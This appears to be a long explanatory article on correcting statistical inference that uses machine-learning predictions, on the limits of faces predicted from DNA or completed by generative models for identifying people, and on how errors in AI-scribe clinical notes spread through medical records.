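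### Post-prediction inference

A researcher using a commercial model usually cannot see its training data or its internal uncertainty. *Methods for correcting inference based on outcomes predicted by machine learning* (Wang, McCormick and Leek, 2020) proposes a way to correct regressions while treating the model as a black box. The method relies on the observation that good predictions often have a simple relationship with the truth, even when they are not equal to it.

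In the simplest version, the analyst uses the checked records to fit a line relating the true outcome to the predicted one. The analyst then applies this line to every prediction in the unchecked records, regresses the adjusted values on the variable of interest, and widens the standard errors to allow for scatter around the line.

This correction fits one line to everybody, which can hide real differences between groups. Suppose the diabetes model flags 12% of women and 12% of men, but 80% of the flags are right for women and 40% for men. Ignoring missed cases, the true rates are 9.6% and 4.8%. A single line fitted to both sexes treats every flag as 60% likely to be right, so the adjusted rate is 7.2% for each and the difference disappears. Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) formally state in *A Moment-Based Generalization to Post-Prediction Inference* that, for the correction to work,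 the errors left over after fitting the line must be uncorrelated with the variables the researcher is studying. In many realistic cases they are correlated.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the final answer instead of the individual predictions. The analyst calculates the quantity of interest from the predictions in the large dataset. In the checked records, the analyst calculates it twice, once from the predictions and once from the truth. The difference shows how far the predictions move the answer, and the analyst subtracts it from the first result. For an average, with n checked and N unchecked records, this is

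estimate = (average prediction in the N records) − (average of prediction minus truth in the n records)

margin = 1.96 × √(σ²_error / n + σ²_pred / N)

where σ²_error is the variance of the model's errors and σ²_pred the variance of its predictions.

The model predicts diabetes in 12.0% of the 10,000 records. In the 500 checked records, it predicts diabetes in 12.4%, but the true rate is 9.0%. It therefore overestimates by 3.4 points, and subtracting that from 12.0% gives a corrected estimate of 8.6%. The errors are +1 for the 25 false alarms, −1 for the 8 missed cases and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 0.065, while the variance of the predictions is 0.106. The margin of error is therefore 1.96 × √(0.065/500 + 0.106/10,000), or 2.3 points.

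The method also recovers the difference between women and men. The model predicts equal rates for the two groups in the large dataset and nearly equal rates in the checked records, where the true rates differ by about 4.8 points. The correction adds those 4.8 points to the model's estimated difference of zero.

Motwani and Witten (2024), in *Revisiting inference after prediction*, compared prediction-powered inference with post-prediction inference. They showed that the first converges on the right answer however poor the model is, whereas the second generally converges on a different one. Post-prediction inference does converge on the right answer if the model gives exactly the average outcome for every combination of its inputs, but in that case so does treating the predictions as data. In their simulations, post-prediction inference looked sound with 300 checked and 300 unchecked records,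 as its inventors had reported, but got worse as the samples grew because its intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

Salerno and colleagues, who include two of the three inventors of post-prediction inference, later found the same result in simulations. In one setting, the variable of interest had no effect, and the prediction model failed to capture its relationship with the outcome. A test at the usual 5% level should report a false positive in 5% of runs. The false positive rate was 100% when predictions were treated as data, 85% with post-prediction inference, and 5% with prediction-powered inference. A repaired version of post-prediction inference reduced its rate to 8%.

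### How much the predictions add

The 500 hand-checked records alone would give an estimate of 9.0%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Adding the 10,000 predictions reduced that margin to 2.3 points, as hand-checking about 84 more records would have done. A million predictions would reduce it only to 2.2, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 checks.

The gain is small partly because the method counts each flag as a full case, although only 60% of the flags are right. Later versions give the predictions a weight w:

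estimate = (truth in checked) + w × (prediction in unchecked − prediction in checked)

When the weight w is 1, this is the original method, and when w is 0, the estimate ignores the model. The analyst estimates the best weight from the data. For diabetes it is about 0.55.

| Method | Estimated rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions treated as data | 12.0% | 0.6 points |
| 500 checked records alone | 9.0% | 2.5 |
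| Prediction-powered inference | 8.6% | 2.3 |
| The same, with the best weight | 8.8% | 1.9 |
| Multiple imputation, 100 datasets | 8.8% | 1.9 |

The weight matters more when the model is bad. If the model had flagged 12% of records at random, the unweighted method would have had a margin of 3.8 points, much wider than using no model at all. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) says that poor predictions only fail to improve precision. That is true of the weighted version, but in the original, unweighted version they can make precision worse. In the simulation by Salerno and colleagues where treating predictions as data always failed, the unweighted intervals were about a third wider than those from the checked data alone, while the weighted intervals were about the same width as those from the checked data.

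With the best weight, n checked records and N predictions give an estimate about as precise as n / (1 − r²N/(N + n)) checked records would give alone, where r is the correlation between prediction and truth. This number cannot exceed n / (1 − r²), however many predictions there are. The diabetes flags have a correlation of 0.67 with the disease, so they could make 500 checked records as informative as about 900 at most. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit would be 549.

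All of these corrections need some real observations, and in the basic version the checked records must be a random sample of the population under study. If doctors had checked only the records that looked odd, the model's error rate on those records would be a poor guide to its error rate on the others. Kluger and colleagues extend the method to samples in which some records have a higher, known chance of selection, or in which researchers check whole districts at a time.

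The model's training data must also exclude the 500 checked records. A model trained on those records will look more accurate on them than it is on others, so the correction will be unreliable and the interval too narrow. A researcher with no other training data can use the method in *Cross-prediction-powered inference*, which divides the checked records into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the rest.

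Predictions can also be good for some people and poor for others. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that adding more predictions can then worsen an estimate from a limited sample, because the noise from the poor ones offsets the information in the good ones. It proposes using the predictions selectively.

Even a perfect correction applies only to the overall figure. It shows that about a quarter of the apparent diabetes cases are surplus, but not which of the 1,200 flagged patients do not have diabetes. A downstream system that acts on individual records still needs a probability for each one.

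### When the explanatory variable is the prediction

Researchers use predictions as explanatory variables as well as outcomes, for example when they relate house prices to features that a model has predicted from satellite images. Kluger and colleagues studied a regression of house prices on income, road density and the brightness of lights at night. In each of 10,000 simulations, they drew 40,000 places from a real dataset and kept the true measurements of lights and roads for only 1,500. For the rest, they used predictions from daytime satellite images.

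Treating the predictions as data consistently overestimated the effect of night lights. Estimates from the 1,500 complete places alone were right on average but varied so much that they were sometimes worse than the biased ones. The corrected estimates were approximately unbiased and varied less than those from the complete places alone. The correction has the same form as the weighted formula above, with three regressions in place of three averages. Its margin of error comes from repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data, so the researcher does not need a new formula for each kind of analysis.

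### Genetic studies of predicted diseases

A *genome-wide association study* tests hundreds of thousands of genetic variants, one at a time, for a link with a disease or trait. Detecting small effects takes very large samples, but the biobanks that hold the DNA often lack measurements of the trait, so many geneticists predict it. The body-fat researchers analysed their predictions for the rest of UK Biobank. They reported far more statistical power than the 4,366 scans gave, and findings that could be replicated in other data. *Genetic association studies using disease liabilities from deep neural networks* applied a similar approach to 44 traits, using disease probabilities that a neural network predicted from health records.

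Miao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Valid inference for machine learning-assisted GWAS*, tested the practice on 408,325 people from UK Biobank whose type 2 diabetes status they knew, 18,147 of whom had the disease. They trained a model on a quarter of these people, hid the diagnoses of the rest and used the model to predict them. They then searched for genetic variants associated with the predictions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the true diagnoses, about as good as in published studies.

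The search found 135 regions of the genome. Only 25 also appeared when Miao and colleagues used the full group's real diagnoses, so 110, or 81%, failed to replicate. This happened mainly because the model relied heavily on HbA1c, a blood test that doctors use to diagnose diabetes. HbA1c rises with blood sugar, but it also depends on how long red blood cells live. Genetic variants that affect red blood cells therefore changed the model's diabetes predictions without changing anyone's risk of diabetes.

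The 81% probably overstates the share of false links. A region counted as a failure if it missed the very strict threshold these studies use, which a real but weak effect can also miss. With the lenient threshold of 0.05, 17% failed to replicate, and 16% failed in a separate study with 74,124 diabetes patients. Those rates are still high for findings that had already passed the strict threshold.

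Geneticists often justify using predicted traits by showing that their genetic effects, taken across the whole genome, correlate with those of the real trait. That check would not have caught the problem here, because the correlation was 0.99. A few variants with misleading effects can make up a large part of the list of discoveries while barely changing the genome-wide correlation.

POP-GWAS, the correction by Miao and colleagues, applies the weighted formula to each variant separately. The researcher predicts the trait for everyone, including people whose true status is known, and then runs three studies. Two use the group with known status, one on the true trait and one on the predicted trait. The third uses the predicted trait in everyone else. A variant that affects only red blood cells is linked to predicted diabetes in both groups, so the two links cancel out. In the diabetes test,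 POP-GWAS found 13 regions, all of which replicated, while analysing only the quarter of people with known diagnoses found 6.

Large samples make an uncorrected error harder to notice because they make a false link look convincingly significant. Cushman (2024) reports in *UW–Madison researchers find persistent problems with AI-assisted genomic studies* that the same research group found a related problem with family history. Some Alzheimer's studies use a parent's diagnosis in place of the participant's own, which can produce a misleading genetic link between Alzheimer's risk and higher cognitive ability.

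Miao and colleagues also used their method to study bone density at 14 places in the skeleton. They had scans for 40,403 people and predictions for another 367,749, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.61 depending on the bone. After correction, the predictions were worth between about 4,000 and 20,000 additional scans, whereas treating them as data would have counted them as 367,749. Adding the corrected predictions raised the number of regions found from 135 to 188.

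## Can a face that a model predicted or filled in identify a person?

Prediction-powered inference and similar methods correct totals and averages, so they don't help a detective identify a person from a single image. In published tests, faces that models predicted from DNA mostly conveyed sex and ancestry, which a suspect shares with thousands of other people. When models filled in the part of a face hidden by a mask, the result resembled the real person more than a stranger would, but much less than a second photograph of the same person. Face recognition software returns a list of names for either kind of image.

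### How face recognition ranks candidates

A face recognition system uses a neural network to turn an image of a face into a *vector*, a list of numbers. ArcFace, a widely used system, produces 512 numbers per face. Its developers trained it on photographs of known people until two photographs of the same person gave similar vectors and photographs of different people did not. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple features, such as the width of a nose.

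To compare two faces with vectors a and b, the program calculates their *cosine similarity*:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂) / (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With only two numbers per face, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) would each have length 5, so their similarity would be (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96.

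In a search, the program compares the image of the unknown person with every image in a database and displays those with the highest similarity scores, perhaps 20 of them, as candidates. If the right person is not in the database, the program still displays the 20 strangers who score highest, and that list looks the same as one that includes him. An operator can set a minimum score, but a minimum that works for photographs may not suit images from a generative model, because their scores can follow a different pattern.

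Face recognition works very well with good photographs. Mehrotra reports that in 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested algorithms on mug shots of 12 million people, and 99.9% of searches identified the right person. Police often have worse images. Clare Garvie, a lawyer who studied how police use face recognition, found that departments had searched with blurry stills, edited photographs and artists' sketches. One New York detective thought a suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson and searched with a photograph of Harrelson.

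### From a DNA sample to a search request

The California case began in 1990, when somebody killed Maria Jane Weidhofer in a Berkeley park. Nearly 30 years later, the East Bay Regional Park District's police sent DNA from the scene to Parabon for *DNA phenotyping*, which means predicting a person's appearance from DNA. A laboratory reads genetic markers, which are places in the genome where people differ, and statistical models turn them into probabilities for traits such as eye colour. Parabon also predicts face shape, using models it trained on DNA and 3D scans from just over 1,000 volunteers.

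For the East Bay police, the company predicted a man with fair skin, brown eyes and hair, bushy eyebrows and no freckles. Its artist then added a short haircut and a moustache, taking the moustache from a witness's description rather than the DNA.

| Step | What the next recipient gets | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Models predict traits from the markers | Probabilities for each trait | Effects of age, diet and injury |
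| Software draws a face | One image | The alternatives and their probabilities |
| An artist finishes it | A complete portrait | Which features came from the DNA |
| Police publish it | A portrait and a caption | The caption, whenever somebody copies only the image |
| A detective requests a search | The image and a written explanation | The explanation, because the software reads only the image |

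The police published the portrait in 2017 to ask the public for tips. In 2020, the detective asked the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which supports local and federal police, to run face recognition on it. Mehrotra found the request in a collection of hacked police records but could not find out what happened next. The center did not answer his questions, and the police declined to comment. In 2021, the center's director told another news outlet that the center runs a search whenever it receives a request.

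Parabon's terms prohibited the search. The company had launched its face predictions around 2015, and police customers soon asked whether they could use the images with face recognition. Ellen Greytak, its director of bioinformatics, told Mehrotra that the question surprised the company because the predictions cannot identify individuals. She said they describe traits such as whether someone's eyes are wider-set than average for their sex and ancestry. Parabon added the ban in 2016, but acknowledged that it "does not have a way to ensure compliance". Officers at every department Mehrotra contacted thought face recognition should at least be an option. When Mehrotra published his report in 2024, no federal rule limited the kinds of image that police could use in a face recognition search.

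Publishing a predicted face can do harm even if no one uses software to match it to a person. In 2022, police in Edmonton, Canada, released a face predicted by Parabon for the suspect in an unsolved 2019 sexual assault. The victim could describe little of her attacker, who was dressed for the cold, and there was no video. According to The Intercept, Parabon had predicted mainly East African ancestry, dark skin, hair and eyes, and no freckles. The image showed an unremarkable Black man, and critics objected that it could implicate nearly every Black man in the city. The police withdrew it after two days, and a senior official admitted he had not adequately considered how broad the description was.

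Parabon kept the image on its website for almost two years. It told The Intercept that it had heard of an arrest and that its prediction had been accurate. The Edmonton police said they had not arrested anyone.

### Testing faces predicted from DNA

Parabon's main evidence for its method is a set of 70 published portraits from cases in which police later identified the person. Accuracy is hard to judge from this set because the company publishes only images that its customers have already made public, and hundreds of agencies have used the service. A viewer who sees a portrait next to the right man's photograph may also notice the similarities more than the differences. A fairer test is whether the prediction can be used to pick the right man out of a group of men of the same ancestry and similar age.

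Human Longevity, a company founded by the geneticist Craig Venter, ran the best-known test of this kind. In *Identification of individuals by trait prediction using whole-genome sequencing data*, Lippert, Sabatini and colleagues (2017) predicted people's faces, voices, ages, heights and other traits from their genomes, then checked how often the predictions picked out the right person's measurements from a small group. The first two rows below come from MIT Technology Review's *Does Your Genome Predict Your Face?*, and the others from the researchers' reply to their critics, *No major flaws in "Identification of individuals by trait prediction"*.

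| Group | Prediction used | Right person chosen | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, mixed | The company's method | About 70% | 5% |
| 20 European men | The company's method | 11% | 5% |
| 10 people, mixed | All traits | 74% | 10% |
| 10 people, mixed | 3D face only | 58% | 10% |
| 10 European men | 3D face only | 13% | 10% |

In a mixed group, knowing that the DNA came from a woman of African ancestry rules out most other people. A simpler DNA test can reveal sex and ancestry without predicting a face. Among European men, who share both, the predicted face did little better than a random choice. Lippert and colleagues acknowledged that their renderings of European men looked almost identical. Jason Piper, a co-author who had since left the company, told MIT Technology Review that the method simply predicted the average face for a person's race.

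Yaniv Erlich, a geneticist at the genealogy company MyHeritage, argued that age, sex and ethnicity alone would have identified people equally well. Lippert and colleagues replied that he had assumed perfect knowledge of all three, whereas they had to predict them from DNA. Within groups of ten people of the same sex and ethnicity, they reported picking the right person 24% to 31% of the time using all the traits together, compared with 16% to 22% using predicted age alone. The genome therefore contained some individual information, but the gain came from combining many traits and was far too small to identify anyone.

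Results from a newer model do not settle whether a predicted face can identify a person. *De Novo Reconstruction of 3D Human Facial Images from DNA Sequence* describes Difface, a model developed with DNA and 3D face scans from 9,674 Han Chinese volunteers. ZME Science reports that its faces differed from the real ones by an average of 3.5 mm when it used DNA alone, and by 2.93 mm when it also used the person's age, sex and body mass index. These errors are hard to interpret without a comparison, because the average face of Han Chinese men may also be within a few millimetres of most of their individual faces. A more useful figure would be how much closer the predicted face is to the real one than the average face is.

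Other geneticists questioned how the Difface researchers measured and presented the model's accuracy. In *Comment on "De Novo Reconstruction of 3D Human Facial Images from DNA Sequence"*, they noted that the model uses 7,842 common genetic variants rather than a full DNA sequence, and that its training data are small by the standards of image-generating models. In *Moving the Fine Print to the Front Page* (2025), they added that the field lacks standards and benchmarks for generating faces from DNA.

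It is also possible to work in the opposite direction, from a face to a genome. Venkatesaramani, Malin and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Re-identification of Individuals in Genomic Datasets Using Public Face Images*, wanted to know whether somebody could use online photographs to put names to anonymous DNA records. They collected 126 genomes from a public database, along with photographs of the same people. Neural networks predicted sex and hair, eye and skin colour from each photograph and kept the likeliest value of each. The researchers then scored every genome against the photograph:

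score = Σ log P(trait in the photograph | genome)

The sum covers the four traits. A genome that makes brown eyes 90% likely therefore scores higher against a photograph of a brown-eyed person than one that makes them 20% likely.

The highest-scoring genome was the right one in up to 25% of cases when the database held about ten people, and almost never when it held more than 100. Even the 25% assumes that the software reads all four traits perfectly. With five guesses per photograph, success approached 80% in the smallest groups and fell to just under 20% above 100 people. Five random guesses in a group of ten would succeed half the time. In every test, the researchers knew that the right genome was in the database, which a real searcher usually would not know.

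Four such traits contain too little information for a large search. Two sexes, four hair colours, three eye colours and three skin colours would give only 72 combinations, and many people would share the common ones. The study does not directly measure how well a detective could get from DNA to a face. None of these tests ran a rendered face through a police face recognition system, so nobody can quote an error rate for what the East Bay detective requested.

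### Completing a masked face

In January 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) killed a civilian in Minnesota. Somebody used xAI's chatbot Grok to remove the mask from a picture of the agent. A reverse image search on the result then led people to wrongly identify the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*.

An unmasked image is harder to assess than a face predicted from DNA because part of it is real. The eyes and forehead come from a photograph, while a model generated the mouth and chin, and there is no visible join. After the Grove case, *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) measured how closely such faces match the people they are supposed to show.

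Cooper and Farid removed the lower half of 400 portraits and asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to restore the full face. They also tried Grok on 80 of them. In a second test, they had ChatGPT and Gemini remove real masks from press photographs of 91 US senators taken during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used ArcFace to compare each result with a real picture of the person. For reference, they also scored pairs of photographs of the same person, of different people of the same sex and race, and of celebrities with their lookalikes.

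| Comparison | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, two photographs | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Lower half restored by Gemini | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Lower half restored by Grok | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Lower half restored by ChatGPT | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Senator's mask removed by ChatGPT | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Senator's mask removed by Gemini | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Celebrity and lookalike | 0.15 | 0.09 |
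| Different people, same sex and race | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The restored faces scored well above lookalikes and well below real photographs of the same person. The half-face test also made high scores easier to get, because each result still contained the upper half of the portrait ArcFace compared it with. The senators' press photographs differed from their official portraits in pose and lighting, as photographs would in a real investigation.

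A similarity of about 0.4 can be enough in a small search but is often too low in a very large one. If strangers' scores follow a bell curve with the average and spread in the last row, the best match among ten strangers will usually score below 0.25, so the unmasked senator would generally come first. Among a million strangers of the same sex and race, the best match would score about 0.43. A second real photograph of the same person, at 0.71, would still score much higher, but an unmasked face would often score lower. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation extends the curve far beyond the 9,800 pairs that Cooper and Farid measured and assumes that generated faces score against strangers as photographs do.

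The result also varies by chance. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, and the similarity to the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, with an average of 0.42. Gemini's 100 versions ranged from 0.21 to 0.36, with an average of 0.28. Under the same assumptions, about 900 strangers in a million would rank ahead of the senator with ChatGPT's worst version, and none would with its best. Someone who generates a single image cannot know whether it is one of the better or worse versions.

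Searching with all 100 versions would reveal some of this uncertainty, because the candidate lists would differ. A name that appeared on every list would deserve more attention than one that appeared once, but all 100 versions would still depend on one photograph of half a face. Comparing different models also has limits. The squared correlation between ChatGPT's and Gemini's scores for the senators was 0.18, so how well one model did on a senator's face only weakly predicted how well the other did. Both models also scored lower on women's faces.

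Newer image models may do better than the ones in this study, but they cannot recover a chin from a photograph that does not show it. They can use the outline of the mask and draw the kind of chin that usually goes with the visible features. A model's training data might also have included photographs of the person, which is more likely for a senator than for an unknown suspect and may have made the test easier.

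A generated face can also wrongly clear someone. After the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, social media users doubted that police had the right man because a widely shared surveillance picture did not look like his mugshot. Cooper and Farid explain that the picture was an AI-enhanced version of a grainy image, and that the model had invented most of the facial features.

### Sharpening a blurred face

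Enhancing low-resolution video raises a similar problem. Software that enlarges a face from 20 by 20 pixels to 160 by 160 calculates 25,600 pixels from 400. Many different faces would produce the same 400 pixels, and the software has to output one of those faces.

Tests of whether this helps face recognition have had mixed results. *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement* (Norman and Farid, 2024) studied programs that sharpen and enlarge images, and found that applying them to every image did not improve recognition. The programs sometimes introduced distortions that people could not see but that affected the recognition software.

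A follow-up paper, *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (Norman and Farid, 2025), tested programs that turn a face towards the camera. Each photograph had a lineup of six: another photograph of the same person and the five most similar photographs in the collection. With unaltered photographs, the recognition system ArcFace ranked the right person first in 89.7% of lineups, and an older system, FaceNet, did so in 76.9%. When one of the programs, CFR-GAN, redrew the lineup faces, the figures fell to 80.4% and 58.7%. With NextFace, which builds a 3D model of the head, accuracy was 43.4% for one system and 25% for the other, although the faces looked plausible. Choosing at random would have been right 17% of the time.

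Restoration worked better when used selectively. Norman and Farid trained a model to predict which lineups would fail, then applied CFR-GAN and a second restoration program, CodeFormer, only to those. Of the 3,178 lineups the model correctly flagged, restoration moved the right person to first place in 221. Of the 292 it flagged by mistake, restoration changed 31 from right to wrong. The net gain was 190 correct identifications in 3,470 lineups, or about 5%. When the researchers applied the same treatment to successful lineups without this filter, 60% failed.

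*Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports a much larger gain on degraded pictures of 3,000 people, where an image-generating model raised recognition accuracy from 29.1% to 84.5%. The pictures came from Labelled Faces in the Wild, a public collection with many celebrity faces, so the model may have been trained on some of them. The starting accuracy was also much lower than in Norman and Farid's lineups, which left more room for improvement.

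Developers usually tune enhancement programs for image quality, but *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the images with the best quality scores are not always the easiest to recognise. Its own method, which concentrates on features that identify a person, outperformed competing programs on both image quality and recognition.

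An examiner still cannot tell from an improvement in average accuracy whether the detail in a particular picture is right. For court use, forensic scientists often express a match as a likelihood ratio and penalise ratios that strongly support the wrong answer. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* found that CodeFormer increased this penalty, and advised against using the program for such evidence. Choosing the best-quality frames from the video worked better.

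Image generators can do the same to a drawing. Police in Goodyear, Arizona, have used AI to turn sketches of suspects into photorealistic portraits. A pencil sketch drawn from a witness's memory is a rough likeness, and it looks like one. To make it look like a photograph, the model has to add skin texture, lighting and exact proportions that the witness may never have described, so viewers can no longer see that the likeness is rough.

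### Judging a match against the original image

NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing*, published on its website in January 2026, requires examiners who search with an AI-enhanced image to decide whether a candidate is a possible match by comparing the candidate with the original, unedited image. Existing forensic standards already required this comparison for a final opinion. The guidance also urges extreme caution in using such tools at all.

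In one of NIST's examples, a search with an image from a security camera returned the right man's mugshot with a low score. Software then enlarged and sharpened the image, which changed the shape of his mouth and added detail around his eyes. In a search with the enhanced image, his mugshot no longer appeared on the candidate list. NIST also warns that enhancement can give high scores to the wrong people, but accepts that it may sometimes bring the right person onto the list.

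The rule stops an examiner from treating invented detail as confirmation. If someone had compared Grove with the masked photograph, a resemblance around the mouth would not have counted as evidence. But the rule applies only after the search, so it cannot add a person who is missing from the list because of the enhanced image. A second search using the original image would help find that person.

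Comparing a candidate with the original image is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the software chose the candidates partly for their resemblance to the visible part of the face. If an examiner finds that a candidate's eyes match those above the mask, much of that similarity is what put him on the list, and treating it as new evidence would count it twice. The original may also be too poor to rule out many people, which is usually why someone enhanced it.

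The rule also needs an unaltered original. If the camera's software filled in detail as it took the picture, the examiner may not know unless the file carries a provenance mark. A face predicted from DNA has no original photograph, so the nearest equivalent check is to compare the suspect's DNA directly with the crime-scene sample.

### The argument that it is only a lead

Police and Parabon rely on that last comparison when they defend predicted faces. Parabon told The Intercept that its images help investigators find suspects, whom they then check with a conventional DNA test. A cold-case detective told Mehrotra that the face was imperfect, but that police should use every tool they had to catch a killer. If the crime-scene sample gives a full DNA profile, the test will clear almost any innocent person the face leads police to, so a bad lead need not end in a wrongful conviction.

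Parabon cites the 1992 murder of Lisa Ziegert in Massachusetts as a success. Greytak has said that in 2016 detectives used the company's predictions to narrow thousands of names in the file to about five. One of the five, Gary Schara, fled when he heard that police had visited. He had written a confession, his DNA matched and he pleaded guilty. But The Intercept found that his wife had reported him to police in 1993 and that investigators had interviewed him several times since. The predictions may have prompted a useful visit to a man police already knew about.

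Critics reply that a lead has consequences before anyone confirms it. After the murder of Karina Vetrano in New York in 2016, police hired Parabon, whose analysis reportedly indicated African ancestry. Police then collected DNA from hundreds of Black men in the area. One was Chanel Lewis, and testing could not rule him out as the source of a trace of DNA from the scene. His first trial ended in a hung jury, and a second jury convicted him in 2019. His lawyers have argued on appeal that the state failed to disclose its use of phenotyping, which they learned about from a leak inside the police department.

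Confirmation is also weaker when the DNA sample is poor. Suppose a partial profile fits one person in 1,000. If police test 300 innocent men, there is a 26% chance that it will fit at least one of them. A full profile, which might fit one person in billions, avoids this problem. With a partial profile, the police need to account for how many people they tested, and the court needs to know how the police chose them.

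Defendants may never learn that such a search took place. Prosecutors generally do not have to disclose tools that police used only to generate leads. Garvie told The Intercept that police in Pinellas County, Florida, were running about 8,000 face recognition searches a month in 2016, but no one had ever disclosed one in a case handled by the local public defender's office. The lack of disclosure also makes the method's error rate hard to estimate, because nobody outside the police can count the leads that failed.

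The image can also affect later evidence. Kara Moore, a psychologist at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that seeing a composite can reshape a witness's memory, and that witnesses may trust the image more if they hear that it came from DNA. If a witness sees a predicted face and later picks out a man who resembles it, police may count the identification as independent support, although it came partly from the prediction.

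The "only a lead" argument is weakest for masked and blurred faces, because there may be no DNA to test. The people who named Grove had only the generated image and a search result, and they published his name before anyone had confirmed the identification.

### Reporting traits one at a time

Susan Walsh's alternative is to give police separate probabilities for eye, hair and skin colour, and never a face. In the Edmonton case, such a report might have listed "dark skin, dark hair, dark eyes, no freckles", with a probability for each. It would have contained much the same information as the image, but readers would have seen at once that it described many people.

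Listing the predicted traits separately in a table of probabilities also prevents the detective from running them through face recognition software, which cannot search with such a table. The detective could instead use the probabilities, for example, to decide which people already in the file to interview first. Using the traits as a strict filter could still exclude the right person about half the time.

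One obstacle is low demand from police, who bring Walsh few cases although her tool is free. She told The Intercept that she suspects departments pay Parabon because they want a single image. Another obstacle is that anyone can now type a list of traits into an image generator and get a realistic face. A trait report would therefore need an explicit instruction not to turn it into a picture, and that instruction would be as hard to enforce as Parabon's ban.

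### Court rules on machine-generated evidence

The US federal courts do not yet have a rule of evidence specifically for machine output. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a draft, Rule 707, for public comment. Under the draft, when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, a judge could admit it only if it met the standards for expert testimony, which require sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The draft exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. Under the normal timetable for federal rules, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

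It would be hard to show that a face predicted from DNA meets those standards. Parabon treats its method as a trade secret, and no independent scientists have validated it. But the draft rule would apply only to evidence that a party presents in court. If police use the face to find a suspect and the prosecution presents only the later DNA match, the judge would have no reason to examine the face under the rule.

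The defence would then have to challenge the search itself. Lewis's lawyers have asked whether a phenotyping result can give police reasonable grounds to suspect a particular man and take his DNA. When The Intercept reported on the appeal, no court had answered that question.

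## How do errors in AI-written clinical notes become patient history and training data?

A sentence in a medical record can follow a patient for life, whereas a face predicted from DNA usually serves one investigation. Most of the people and programs that rely on that sentence never heard the conversation it came from. *AI scribes* now write many of these sentences by listening to consultations and drafting the clinical notes, which doctors are supposed to check and sign. The patient's words are an observation, and the draft is a model's inference about what the patient said, what it meant and which parts are worth keeping.

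### One remark on its way through the record

Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "I think penicillin gave me a rash when I was little, but my mother was never sure." The AI scribe first transcribes the conversation. If a cough covers the last few words, the transcript mentions the rash but leaves out the mother's doubt, and nothing in it shows that some words were hard to hear.

The scribe then drafts a note and writes "Penicillin (rash)" under the allergies heading. Entries under that heading list a drug and a reaction, so the note omits the "I think", the mother's doubt and the patient's age at the time. Once the doctor signs the note, the entry counts as the doctor's own statement, and a later reader cannot tell whether the doctor asked about the rash or overlooked the line.

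At the next visit, someone copies the entry into a new note as "known penicillin allergy", without the date or the source. After a few more visits, several notes list the allergy, and a reader may mistake one remark for several confirmations. A billing clerk or a program then adds the code for penicillin allergy, which has no option for "possibly". Finally, another model summarises the record for a hospital admission and writes "allergic to penicillin". The doctor treating the patient's infection therefore chooses a different antibiotic, which may work less well.

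Although nobody in this example invented anything, each step kept the drug and the reaction, which look like the important part, and dropped the words indicating how far to trust them.

### Errors in the draft

Scribes also make plainer mistakes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes. Language models searched the resulting 565 notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 177 notes (31.3%).

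In several of these errors, the scribe recorded something said or planned as something observed. In one telephone consultation, the doctor said an examination was impossible, yet the note contained a physical examination section describing a rash. Another note recorded a heart tracing as done in the clinic that day, although the patient still had to arrange it with reception. A third listed a patient's home temperature reading as a clinic measurement and gave it as 13.7°C. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

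The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strictly the checkers judged. In a sample of the same notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the review standard. One doctor upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors and another upheld all 12 in a separate sample, but the two also accepted all 13 of the possible errors they saw that the models had rejected. The models may have been too strict about what counted as an error, or doctors may tend to agree with any error they are shown. The scribes also had no access to a patient record, which in a hospital might have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

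### How an omission becomes a denial

Information missing from a conversation can become a negative finding in the clinical note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial scribes on recordings of five scripted consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or caregiver. Medical students acted out the scripts, which included 20 deliberate mistakes by the interpreter.

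| What the interpreter did | Error reached scribe A's note | Error reached scribe B's note |
|---|---|---|
| Left something out | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Changed something | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Added something | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All errors | 11 of 20 (55%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

In one scene, the clinician asked about bright red blood in the stool or black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. The interpreter asked in Spanish only about bright red blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes recorded that the patient had no black stools either.

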